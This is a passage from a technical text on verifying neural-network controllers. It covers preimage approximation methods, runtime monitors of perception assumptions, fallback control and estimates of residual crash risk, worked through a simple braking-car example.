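Better bounds don't always fix this. The faulty network with three extra ReLUs satisfies v ≤ 5 for x̂ up to about 10.05 metres and again from about 10.97 to 12, but it commands 14.25 metres per second at x̂ = 10.5. The tightest over-approximation without a gap is x̂ ≤ 12, which includes 10.5, so using it as a precondition would allow the spike.

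### Exact preimages

Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, describe how to compute the exact preimage of a network with ReLUs or other piecewise-linear activations. The algorithm works backwards through the layers, and each layer takes two steps:

1. Undo the activation. Split the space according to which neurons are positive. A positive neuron passes its value on, so it keeps the constraints on its output. The other neurons output zero, so they may have any value up to zero, provided that zero is an allowed output.
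2. Undo the linear part. If the allowed values satisfy Cy ≤ d and the layer computes y = Wx + b, the inputs must satisfy CWx ≤ d − Cb.

For the car, the first step gives two pieces, 0 < z ≤ 5 and z ≤ 0, where z = 0.5x̂ − 1. The second step turns them into 2 < x̂ ≤ 12 and x̂ ≤ 2, which combine to give x̂ ≤ 12.

Each piece is a polyhedron, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Each combination of active and inactive ReLUs can define one piece, so k layers of n ReLUs produce up to 2ᵏⁿ pieces. Many combinations never occur. The faulty car network has four ReLUs and 16 combinations, but estimates can produce only five of them. Forets and Schilling likewise found that most pieces were empty in networks with many neurons per layer, where splitting the space into every combination is infeasible.

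Exact preimages can reveal behaviour that testers might not think to check. Forets and Schilling trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to approximate x²/20 for x from −20 to 20, then computed which inputs give outputs from 100 to 105. These inputs ran from −80.88 to −77.35 and from 68.46 to 71.48, whereas the true parabola reaches those values at about ±45. They also proved that the network never outputs a negative number by showing that no input gives an output of zero or less.

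### PREMAP

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, approximate preimages with the same kind of linear bounds that CROWN uses. Their method extends Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*. To compute an under-approximation, it proceeds as follows:

1. Write the required output as inequalities of the form g(x) ≥ 0, and choose a box of inputs.
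2. Compute a linear lower bound on each g over the box. Wherever all these lower bounds are at least zero, the property holds. That part of the box is a polytope, meaning a bounded polyhedron.
3. Adjust the slopes of the bounds to make the polytope as large as possible.
4. Use random samples to find the box where the polytope misses most of the preimage, and split that box in two, on either an input or a neuron, as in branch-and-bound.
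5. Repeat from step 2 on the new boxes until the polytopes cover a chosen share of the preimage.

For an over-approximation, the method uses upper bounds on g instead. In both cases the result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes, and it is valid no matter when the engineer stops the algorithm.

For the car, the estimate x̂ ranges from 0 to 20 metres and the property is v ≤ 5. The upper line for the ReLU gives v ≤ 0.45x̂, which is at most 5 when x̂ ≤ 11.1. This under-approximation covers 93% of the preimage. Splitting the box at 10 metres recovers the rest. In the lower half, the new upper line is 0.4x̂, so the speed is at most 4 and the property holds throughout. In the upper half, the ReLU is always active, so the bound is exact and the property holds up to x̂ = 12.

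The coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage, so it is below 100% for an under-approximation and above 100% for an over-approximation. If a property holds on half of a box, 90% coverage means the polytopes fill 45% of the box.

The table gives results for four control networks. For the last three tasks, it uses the widest input range that Zhang and colleagues tried:

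| Task | Hidden neurons | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space | 2 × 10 | 94.5%, 4 polytopes, 1.1 s | 108.1%, 4 polytopes, 1.1 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 2 × 64 | 75.5%, 66 polytopes, 31 s | 124.6%, 22 polytopes, 11 s |
| Landing a spacecraft | 2 × 64 | 75.1%, 97 polytopes, 76 s | 124.9%, 90 polytopes, 72 s |
| Rejoining a flight formation | 2 × 256 | 75.0%, 677 polytopes, 590 s | 124.4%, 43 polytopes, 42 s |

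The algorithm stops when it reaches its target, which was 90% or 110% for parking and 75% or 125% for the other tasks. An exact method averaged 53 minutes on the parking network. On nine VCAS networks, it averaged 106 minutes and returned 131 polytopes, whereas PREMAP covered 90.8% of the preimage with 15 polytopes in 11 seconds.

Halving input ranges works when there are few inputs. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 input pixels and six layers of 100 neurons, Zhang and colleagues split on neurons instead. When every pixel could change by up to 0.09, they covered 75% of the correctly classified images with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. The polytopes covered only 43% when the pixels in a 4 × 4 patch at the centre could take any value.

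### The 2025 version

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) introduced PREMAP2 in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*. It chooses which neurons to split based on how much error their linear bounds cause, and it draws new samples when a box has too few. After each split, it also tightens the bounds on earlier layers.

They tested it on 32 × 32 images of traffic signs with patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels. The goal was to cover 90% of the preimage within ten minutes. For a fully connected network with three layers of 300 neurons, the share of cases that reached this goal rose from 50% to 85%. For a convolutional network, whose first layer alone has 28,800 neurons, it rose from 36% to 70%.

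The gains on control tasks are harder to interpret because Björklund and colleagues made both versions split on neurons, which works poorly for the original PREMAP when there are few inputs. On the formation task, the original covered almost nothing in ten minutes and PREMAP2 covered 46.5%. But Zhang and colleagues had covered 75.1% of the same input range in about three minutes by splitting on inputs. So for networks with few inputs, what is split can matter more than which version is used.

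### INVPROP

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduces INVPROP, which computes over-approximations. Its main idea is to use the required output to tighten the bounds inside the network. An ordinary verifier derives those bounds from the input region, which here is the whole domain, so its bounds are very loose.

Suppose Hf(x) + d ≤ 0 describes the outputs of interest. INVPROP looks for the lowest value of some linear function cᵀx over the inputs that produce them. For any γ ≥ 0, the following expression is a lower bound on that value:

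min over x of cᵀx + γᵀ(Hf(x) + d)

This holds because the term with γ is never positive for an input that produces such an output. Each choice of c gives one flat side of the over-approximation.

For the car, suppose the dangerous outputs are v ≥ 5 and the estimate is between 0 and 100 metres. With c = 1 and γ = 2, the expression to minimise is x̂ + 2(5 − v). On this range the upper line for the ReLU gives v ≤ 0.49x̂, so the expression is at least 10 and no estimate below 10 metres is dangerous. INVPROP then repeats the calculation on the range from 10 to 100. The ReLU is always active there, so v equals 0.5x̂ − 1 and the expression is exactly 12. Two rounds give the exact answer, x̂ ≥ 12.

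Kotha and colleagues used this to find states to avoid in advance. One system, whose state variables are position and velocity, must stay out of a small region. They computed the set of states from which it enters that region after one to ten steps. The computed set had 1.46 times the volume of the true set, compared with 4,021 times for the previous best method, and took 18 seconds to compute instead of 43. Repeated rounds were essential in this example because they shrank the excess volume by about four orders of magnitude.

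Refining the bounds of every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth. Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with a later version of INVPROP that can also compute under-approximations. On the formation task, INVPROP reached 44% coverage in six minutes, while PREMAP reached 77% in 13 seconds. But for the pole on a cart, INVPROP's over-approximation was tighter (112% against PREMAP's 124%), though it took 225 seconds and PREMAP took 6. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining INVPROP's bounds with PREMAP's splitting.

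An engineer can also compute both kinds of approximation for the same property. Kotha and colleagues used a small classifier with an extra output for "unlike the training data", and their over-approximation identified inputs that the network certainly rejects. Björklund and colleagues added an under-approximation, which identifies inputs that the network certainly accepts, so only the inputs between the two approximations remain undecided. These results describe only what the network does, so an input that it certainly accepts may still be unlike the training data.

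### Rules over hidden neurons

Prophecy, a method from Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, looks for preconditions in the network's own activity. It considers patterns that require certain neurons to be on (positive) or off (zero). A pattern σ is a valid precondition for an output property P if

for all x, σ(x) ⇒ P(f(x))

In the faulty car network, "the neuron ReLU(x̂ − 10) is off" is a valid precondition for v ≤ 5. If that neuron is off, the estimate is at most 10 metres, the other two extra neurons are also off, and the speed is at most 4.

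Gopinath and colleagues find patterns in two ways. The first refines a pattern step by step, using Reluplex to check it. The second trains a decision tree on recorded activations to predict whether the output property holds. A pattern from the tree is a guess until a verifier proves it. If the proof takes too much computation, testing the pattern on held-out data gives statistical evidence rather than a certificate.

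A pattern that includes every neuron feeding into its other neurons corresponds to a set of linear inequalities on the inputs. An engineer can read such a rule, but it often applies to very few inputs. For example, a pattern that fixes every neuron to its state for one image may hold only for that image and a few near-copies. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look for patterns within a single hidden layer, which can group inputs that differ in their pixels but activate that layer in similar ways.

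A rule like "if neuron 12 is on and neuron 40 is off, the output is 'turn left'" means little to the engineer who builds the camera, because the camera's design can't directly control individual neurons. One can rewrite the rule as a condition on inputs, but this takes a separate piece for every on/off combination of the earlier neurons, so the number of pieces again grows exponentially. The rule also applies only to this set of weights, so someone has to find and prove it again after retraining.

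Such rules are more useful inside a proof. Gopinath and colleagues used patterns in a middle layer to split proofs about ACAS Xu in two. A verifier first proves that every input in the region produces the pattern, then that the pattern guarantees the output. Each proof covers only part of the network, which reduced the total computation.

### Using an inferred condition

An inferred condition on inputs can become the assumption that the upstream component must satisfy. At a true distance of 6 metres, the speed must be at most 5, so the camera's distance estimate x̂ must be at most 12 metres. Repeating this for every true distance x gives x̂ ≤ 2x, the weakest assumption found earlier by algebra. A looser under-approximation of the allowed inputs puts a stricter requirement on the camera. If the inferred condition at 6 metres were x̂ ≤ 11.1, the camera could overestimate the distance by at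 most 5.1 metres instead of 6.

The system can also check the condition during operation and switch to a fallback if an input fails it. This check adds little when the property concerns the network's current output, because the system can run the network and check whether v ≤ 5. It is more useful when the property concerns later behavior. In the ten-step example, a command that looks harmless may lead to the forbidden region, and a precomputed set of states to avoid gives a warning before that happens. The set must over-approximate the dangerous states, and the warning depends on the system moving as the model predicts.

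### Volume and probability

Coverage by volume counts every input in the box equally, but some inputs occur far more often than others. Suppose an engineer proves a property of the car's network for distance estimates from 20 to 100 metres, which is 80% of the range from 0 to 100. If the car starts 100 metres from the obstacle and its camera estimates the distance exactly, the car is within 20 metres after three seconds. In a minute with one estimate per second, the proof covers three of the 60 estimates.

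The mismatch is much worse for images. Consider a 4 × 4 patch of grey pixels that can each take any value. A real sticker might be uniformly dark, but only about 7 in a trillion of these patches have all 16 pixels in the darkest fifth of the range. The network could misclassify every one of them while the preimage filled more than 99.999999999% of the volume, and random sampling would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

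For the same reason, high coverage is not a proof of robustness. In one digit query, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, while PREMAP found two polytopes in 3 seconds that covered 100% of the box "up to sampling error". The network provably classifies every image in the two polytopes correctly, but the 100% means only that sampling found no point in the box outside them. A robustness claim would also need the same check for gaps as any other set of cells.

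Björklund and colleagues point out that the volume guarantees Zhang and colleagues describe as exact rely on volumes estimated from samples, and they add confidence intervals. With 2,000 samples per box, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide in most of their tests. They also let the user weight each sample, so that coverage measures probability instead of volume. In one example, they gave less weight to patches brighter than anything else in a dark photograph.

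Weighting fails if the samples include too few realistic inputs. Björklund and colleagues check for this with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw(x))² / Σw(x)²

If 20 of 2,000 samples have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the effective sample size is 20. They treat an effective sample size below about 1% of the actual number of samples as a warning. For the dark sticker, 2,000 uniform samples would almost certainly include none that matter. It would make more sense to compute the preimage over variables that describe realistic stickers, such as position, size and shade, by joining a generative model to the network.

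Prophecy measures coverage as a probability called support, the share of inputs that follow a pattern. Gopinath and colleagues estimate it from training or test data when they don't know the true distribution. This avoids counting images that never occur, but the estimate is only as representative as the data. If the car's test set contains mostly distant obstacles, a rule that holds only beyond 20 metres will appear to cover most of the car's driving.

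## Checking at run time that the proof still applies

The braking car's proof holds only while its camera stays within 0.5 metres of the truth, and nobody can guarantee that in advance for every road and every kind of weather. A runtime monitor can look for signs that the camera has failed. It can check whether the estimate lies in a verified cell, whether the image resembles the training images, and whether successive estimates fit the car's own motion. These checks catch different faults:

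| | Is the estimate in a verified cell? | Does the image resemble the training images? | Do the estimates fit the car's motion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 140 metres | Alarm | Uncertain | Alarm |
| Glare turns 5 metres into 12 | Silent | Uncertain | Alarm, if the last estimate was right |
| Every estimate is 8 metres too long | Silent up to 92.5 metres | Uncertain | Silent |
| Error grows by 0.9 metres per second | Silent | Uncertain | Alarm, if the monitor keeps a history |
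| Cost | A few comparisons | Training data and false alarms | A reliable measurement of speed |

### Is the estimate in a verified cell?

To test one box, the monitor compares each input with a lower and an upper limit, so the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network take ten comparisons. It raises an alarm if the input point lies in no verified cell, or in a cell that the engineer recorded as a failure. Safety Nets use this kind of check to determine when to switch from the network to stored table entries.

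The car's verified cells cover estimates from 0.5 to 100.5 metres, so an estimate of 140 metres triggers the alarm. If glare makes the camera return 12 metres when the obstacle is 5 metres away, the estimate lies in the verified cell from 9 to 17 metres and the monitor raises no alarm. The network then commands 5 metres per second, and the car hits the obstacle. The certificate for that cell still holds because the failure was in the camera, which violated its contract.

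For image networks, by contrast, the same check would raise the alarm almost constantly, because nearly every image from a moving camera lies outside all the balls for which someone has proved local robustness.

### Does the image resemble the training images?

An image full of glare may look unlike anything in the training data even when the resulting estimate looks ordinary. One way to notice this is to watch the neurons inside the perception network. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, build such a monitor for image classifiers:

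1. Run the trained network on its training images again. For each image that it classifies correctly, record which neurons in a layer near the output are on.
2. Store the recorded patterns for each class in a binary decision diagram.
3. Add every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons.
4. In operation, raise an alarm if the new image's pattern is not in the set for the class that the network chose.

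Lookup time is at most proportional to the number of monitored neurons. The diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for larger layers the monitor covers only the neurons that most affect the decision.

They tested a monitor over 40 neurons on a handwritten-digit classifier that gets 1.19% of test images wrong. Their percentages correspond to the following counts for the 10,000 images of the standard test set:

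| Neurons allowed to differ (γ) | Alarms | Alarms on misclassified images | Misclassified images without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

With γ = 2, the monitor raises false alarms on only 0.4% of correctly classified images, but it misses 84% of the errors. At one image per second, even that false-alarm rate would stop a vehicle about every four minutes.

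On traffic signs, with a monitor for stop signs only and γ = 3, more than half the alarms were real errors. The published percentages fit a sample of 240 images with 11 alarms, 6 of them real errors, so this result probably rests on very few cases. Both tests used ordinary test images, so they measure how well the monitor finds mistakes under familiar conditions and give little evidence of how well it would detect fog or glare.

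An alarm from such a monitor always means that the pattern is absent from the stored set, and Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. But a safety argument relies on the cases where there is no alarm, and those guarantee only that a similar pattern occurred in training.

A monitor can store ranges of neuron values instead of on/off patterns. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) groups the training images of each class into clusters by their values in a hidden layer, and draws the smallest box around each cluster. The monitor rejects the network's answer if a new image falls outside every box for the chosen class. Checking each box takes at most 2d comparisons for a layer with d neurons, and the method works with any activation function.

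In their small example, the training images of one class produce values from 0 to 0.04 at one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 at another. A new image with values of 0.04 and 0.39 lies inside the box, although no training image had both values that high. Splitting the data into more clusters removes some of this empty space, and enlarging the boxes reduces false alarms. The researchers prove that false alarms disappear once no further image of a known class could enlarge a box, but nobody can confirm from a finite set of images that this condition holds. They also acknowledge that an image of something new can fall inside a box, and suggest running another detector alongside.

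The cut-off between "on" and "off" doesn't have to be zero. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes using each neuron's average value. Whatever the cut-off, the monitor measures how similar an image is to the training data, while the proof depends on a limit on the camera's error. An estimate can be accurate for an unfamiliar image and inaccurate for a familiar one.

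### Do the estimates fit the car's motion?

Comparing successive estimates with the distance driven catches the glare that the cell check missed. If the car is 8 metres from the obstacle and drives towards it at 3 metres per second, the estimate one second later should be about 5 metres, not 12.

In *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, Mitsch and Platzer (2018) derive such checks from safety proofs in differential dynamic logic. They extend ModelPlex, the method that VerSAILLE uses to turn a control envelope into a monitor formula. The extended monitor has access only to measurements, not the true state, so it accepts two successive measurements if some true value near the first could lead, under the equations of motion, to a true value near the second.

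With a camera error of at most 0.5 metres, an estimate may differ by up to 1 metre from the value predicted from the previous estimate and the car's speed. Comparing consecutive estimates therefore doesn't detect an error that grows by 0.9 metres per second, even though it reaches 9 metres after ten seconds.

Mitsch and Platzer solve this by tracking the range of true values that fits all earlier measurements. Suppose the first estimate is 50 metres, which puts the true distance between 49.5 and 50.5. One second later, after allowing for the distance driven, the estimate is 0.9 metres too long. If the camera is within its contract, the obstacle must have been between 50.4 and 51.4 metres away at the start, which narrows the range to 50.4 to 50.5. After another second, the estimate is 1.8 metres too long, which implies a starting distance between 51.3 and 52.3. No value fits all three estimates,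 so the monitor raises an alarm.

This calculation relies on knowing exactly how far the car has driven. If the wheels can slip, the range must widen at every step, and a slow enough drift becomes invisible again. (The TaxiNet assumption monitor has the same weakness.)

The safety theorem also assumes that sensor errors never exceed the stated bound. An alarm shows that either the camera or the model of motion is wrong, but the absence of an alarm proves safety only if the camera's error is within 0.5 metres. A camera that always reads 8 metres too long raises no alarm, with or without a history. Mitsch and Platzer leave such faults to sensor fusion, which compares several sensors. For the car, a radar beside the camera could reveal this constant error if the radar does not have the same error.

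In simulations with randomly injected disturbances and noisy sensors, their train monitor raised an alarm during every violation and gave false alarms on 2% of harmless steps. The flight monitor also caught every violation, but it gave false alarms on 19% of harmless steps and was tested in only five short runs. For a water tank, 6% of the steps without an alarm were violations.

### Combining several monitors

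A proof usually has several assumptions, and no single monitor can check them all. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proposes splitting the assumptions into parts that separate monitors can check and combining the monitors' confidences. The split depends on what the system can observe and which monitoring techniques are available.

Suppose one monitor gives 95% confidence that the camera is within its contract, and another gives 99% confidence that the car moves as commanded. If both confidences are well calibrated, both assumptions hold with a probability of at least 94%, even if the faults tend to occur together. With ten assumptions at 99% each, the guaranteed probability is 90%. The system may stay safe even when an assumption fails, so a low combined confidence does not mean that a crash is likely. The paper therefore also bounds the chance of safety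 in that case, based on how closely each assumption is tied to safety.

### Checking a certificate during operation

Sometimes the proof itself is in doubt, because verifying a neural barrier certificate over the whole state space may take too long. The system will visit only a tiny part of that space, so *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) verifies the certificate just ahead of the system while it runs. At each step, a monitor computes every state the system could reach within a chosen time and checks the certificate on those states. The monitor needs the equations of motion and the limits on the controller's commands, but not the controller itself.

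They tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a decision every 0.1 seconds. Offline verification took 50 and 253 seconds for the two smallest certificates. It timed out after two hours on one with 8 layers of 16 neurons, and refuted one with 16 layers of the same width. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average for every certificate, even when predicting 20 seconds ahead.

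The monitor warns more often when it looks further ahead. For the refuted certificate, it warned in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. Some of the additional warnings may concern states the satellite would never have reached, because the monitor allows for every thrust the controller could command.

The guarantee requires every check to finish before the next observation. Checks take 16 milliseconds on average, but an occasional one could still be too slow. The researchers expect slower checks near the boundary of the certified set, where they also warn that the fallback may come too late.

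### Raising the alarm in time

Software can often stop when it detects an error, but a car cannot undo a collision, so a monitor that checks only for collisions raises the alarm too late. The monitor must raise the alarm while the system is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback can keep it safe.

The braking car stops instantly, so it can recover from any distance of 1 metre or more, as long as the alarm comes before the car carries out the dangerous command. A car with momentum needs room to stop. In the earlier example it needed v²/10 metres, which is 40 metres at 20 metres per second. If the monitor and brakes together take one second to respond, the car travels another 20 metres before it starts to slow. Since nobody knows when the camera will fail, the normal controller must always keep x ≥ v + v²/10, and the distance must be larger still if the car can accelerate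 during that second.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) states the general requirement that the worst possible movement during the total delay must stay inside the recoverable set, and the monitor's measurements must be good enough to determine whether the state is safe.

How soon a monitor can detect a violation depends on what went wrong. It can reject a bad command before the command reaches the brakes, and Mitsch and Platzer prove that substituting a permitted command keeps the system within its invariant. It can detect a slipping wheel only after the car has moved differently from the model. Their theorem for this case applies to a fallback that intervenes when the violation starts, before any measurement can reveal it, so a real system needs enough margin to stay safe until the next measurement.

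### Keeping a fallback ready

The fallback must also work without the component that has failed. Braking to a stop needs no camera, but a drone that lands blindly may come down on a busy road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, design the normal controller so that a safe fallback always exists. MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first and then plans again. Their version works as follows:

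1. Choose a recovery set, in which the system can stay safe indefinitely without the camera. For an aircraft on the ground, this could be standing still on the runway.
2. At each step, compute a normal plan and a fallback plan. The fallback may use only reliable measurements, and it must reach the recovery set for every disturbance and camera error within the stated bounds.
3. Require both plans to begin with the same action, and carry out that action.
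4. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, continue with the stored fallback plan. Otherwise, return to step 2.

After an alarm, the system follows a stored plan made from the previous estimate, so it never uses the suspect one. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays within its limits if a fallback exists at the start and the monitor catches the first excessive error.

In one simulation, a drone has to cross a road and may land on either side but not on the road. The controller slows the drone until it has a plan that would carry the drone across without vision. A controller that looks for a fallback only after the camera fails lands the drone on the road.

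The theorem still requires a monitor that catches the first error to exceed its bound. Sinha and colleagues take an ordinary detector of unfamiliar images, which returns an anomaly score but no guarantee, and set its alarm threshold using recorded failures. They run the system many times with the true state available and record the anomaly score in each run when the error first exceeds its bound.

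Suppose they have 99 such scores and set the threshold at the ninth lowest. If a new failure comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is 9%. This reasoning needs independent samples, and successive images from one run are not independent. Using only the first failure in each run avoids the problem. The general bound on the probability of missing a failure is

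δ + 1/(n + 1) + D

where δ is the chosen risk tolerance, n is the number of recorded failures, and D measures how much failures in operation differ from the recorded ones. With a poor detector the bound still holds, but the threshold must be so low that false alarms are common.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft whose network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings. In an initial test without a fallback, rain began after 20 seconds and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. They then used 100 runs in varied weather to set the threshold and another 900 to test it. The share of missed failures stayed within the bound at every tolerance, and false alarms were close to zero for tolerances as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway.

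In more than 80% of the runs that ended with the fallback, the aircraft would otherwise have failed. In most of the others, the camera's error had probably exceeded its bound without endangering the aircraft. A wider bound would avoid some of these stops but force the controller to leave more room in normal operation. The method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm.

The 900 test runs drew their weather from the same distribution as the 100 calibration runs, so D was zero by design. For weather that the calibration runs did not include, D is unknown and the bound may guarantee nothing.

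### Correcting the estimate instead of stopping

An inverse contract offers an alternative to stopping, because it returns the set of true states that could have produced an estimate. Miao and colleagues use one to correct a simulated car that follows its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead:

1. Obtain an estimate from the usual perception software.
2. Query a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, several times. Each answer is one possible true state.
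3. Discard the states outside the invariant, and choose the riskiest of the rest.
4. Give the controller the values that a perfect sensor would return in that state.

They prove that the car stays safe if the true state is always in the set and if any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition suits braking, since a speed that is safe with an obstacle at 5 metres is also safe with one at 10. It is harder to meet for steering, because moving right can keep a car near the left edge in its lane but push a car near the right edge out.

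The tests combined three roads, three controllers and six kinds of weather, for a total of 54 scenarios. All were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe with the real perception software. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe, and these took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect perception. In clear weather, where the car needed no correction, the delay was between 1.0% and 4.6%.

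Miao and colleagues blame the 12 remaining failures on true states outside the learned set, which break the theorem's first condition. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the set's miss rate of about 9% on test data suggests it missed some true states in the successful runs too. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another succeeded in all 15 of its bad-weather scenarios. Some controllers may be less affected by a wrong set, or may steer the car into fewer states where the set is wrong.

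For the braking car, a correction based on the original contract would treat an estimate of 12 metres as 11.5. If glare had hidden an obstacle at 5 metres, the car would drive at 4.75 metres per second and end up 25 centimetres from it. An inverse contract learned from images with glare might include 5 metres, and the car would then drive at a safe 1.5 metres per second. It would also drive that slowly whenever the obstacle really was 12 metres away.

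## Estimating the risk that no proof covers

Certificates, contracts and monitors leave some chance of a crash, and a safety argument has to put a number on it. Each of the braking car's decisions falls into one of four cases:

- Certified and conforming. The estimate is in a verified cell, the camera is within its contract and the car moves as modelled. The proof rules out a crash.
- Outside and caught. No verified cell contains the estimate, which might be 140 metres. The monitor raises an alarm and the car brakes.
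- Outside and missed. No verified cell contains the estimate, but the monitor stays silent, perhaps because of a software fault.
- Inside but wrong. The estimate is in a verified cell, but a premise of the proof is false. Glare that turns 5 metres into 12 belongs here, and so does a bug in the verifier.

The chance of a crash in an hour is therefore at most

P(caught, but the fallback fails) + P(missed) + P(inside but wrong)

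where each term is the chance that the event happens at least once in that hour. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm once in 100 hours, and the brakes fail once in 100,000 alarms. The first term is then 10⁻⁷. If the second is 10⁻⁸ and the third is 10⁻⁴, the total is about 10⁻⁴, and nearly all of it comes from wrong estimates inside verified cells. Verifying more cells would hardly change it.

The last two terms are also the hardest to measure, because neither event triggers an alarm. An engineer can count alarms in the car's log, but must compare the estimates with the true distances to find the wrong ones.

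Adding a second monitor may help less than its test results suggest. If the camera is badly wrong once in 10,000 hours and the new monitor catches 99% of faults, multiplying the camera's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate gives a risk of 10⁻⁶ per hour. But if the camera's faults come from glare and glare blinds the monitor too, the risk stays near 10⁻⁴ per hour. The calculation should therefore use the monitor's miss rate on the camera's actual failures. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) allows for this by letting the driving policy, including its safety monitors, fail more often when perception has failed. The extra failures matter little in that model, but this result depends on the assumption that perception fails only once in 10,000 to a million cases.

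### From one decision to an hour

Suppose the camera breaks its contract with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per decision, and the car makes 3,600 decisions an hour. The probability that the camera breaks its contract at least once in an hour is at most the sum of the per-decision probabilities (the union bound), which is 3,600 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.36.

The union bound holds no matter how the violations are related. If they were independent, the chance of at least one in an hour would be 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁴)³⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.30. If the camera were wrong throughout one hour in 10,000 and right the rest of the time, the chance would be 10⁻⁴.

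Suppose the target is at most one crash in a million hours. If every contract violation counts as a crash, the probability that the camera violates its contract must be at most 10⁻⁶ / 3,600, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, per decision.

Testing can't realistically confirm such a rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, an engineer needs about 30,000 samples without a failure. For a rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, the engineer needs about 10¹⁰ samples, or about 340 years of driving at one image per second. If one sample fails, the requirement rises from about 3/p samples to about 4.7/p.

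The samples must also be independent. A car collects 30,000 images in a little over eight hours, but they may all show the same road in the same weather. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes so much data that engineers must also report the estimate's uncertainty.

Counting only dangerous errors would relax the requirement. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score a missed object by the braking or steering needed to avoid it, and a phantom object by the speed the car loses. On two driving datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds. If 93% of the camera's violations were harmless, the permitted rate would rise about 14-fold, to 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is still 25,000 times stricter than 10⁻⁴.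 They also caution that their scores do not replace closed-loop validation.

### Turning a confusion matrix into a Markov chain

Another way is to calculate how often errors actually lead to a crash. This requires a probabilistic abstraction of perception, which gives the probability of each estimate in each true state. Watson and colleagues build one for each environment condition:

1. Run the perception network on images with known true states, all taken in condition e. Count how often state s leads to estimate y, and call the count Cₑ(s, y). The table of these counts is a confusion matrix.
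2. Divide each count by the total for its state, which gives the probability αₑ(s, y).
3. For each pair of states s and s′, add up αₑ(s, y) over every estimate y that makes the controller move the system from s to s′. The result is the probability of that step.
4. Use a model checker to compute the probability of reaching an error state.

The step probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Suppose that when the braking car is 4 metres from the obstacle, its camera reads the distance correctly in 99 images out of 100 and as 10 metres in the other. The car then moves to 3 metres with probability 0.99 and hits the obstacle with probability 0.01.

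Earlier work on TaxiNet, the aircraft taxiing system, used one matrix for all images. Watson and colleagues made separate ones for bright and dark images because TaxiNet estimates headings much less accurately in the dark. When the aircraft was near the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet estimated both position and heading correctly for 499 dark images. For another 621, it got the position right but estimated a heading more than 11.67° to one side. The corresponding numbers for bright images were 964 and 44.

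They call 20 steps in one lighting condition a scenario and summarise it by a matrix A and a vector b. The entry b(s) is the probability of an error during the scenario when it starts in state s, and A(s, s′) is the probability of ending in s′ without an error. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

so the probability of an error is the chance of one in the first scenario plus the chance of getting through the first and having one in the second. An error means breaking the 8-metre or the 35° limit. The table shows the worst-case probability of an error over two scenarios, when the aircraft starts in the stated position with a probability of at least 90%:

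| Lighting | On the centre line, pointing straight | Within 4.8 m of the centre line | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| All images pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For the first starting position, the pooled model overestimates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and estimates the risk in the dark at a little over half its actual size.

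### Bounding the error over any order of scenarios

Engineers often don't know in which order the conditions will occur. Watson and colleagues therefore look for a condition φ on the probabilities of the states at the start of a scenario. Suppose that whenever φ holds, every scenario has an error probability of at most ε, and φ holds again afterwards for the runs without an error. Then any sequence of k scenarios, in any order, has an error probability of at most

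1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

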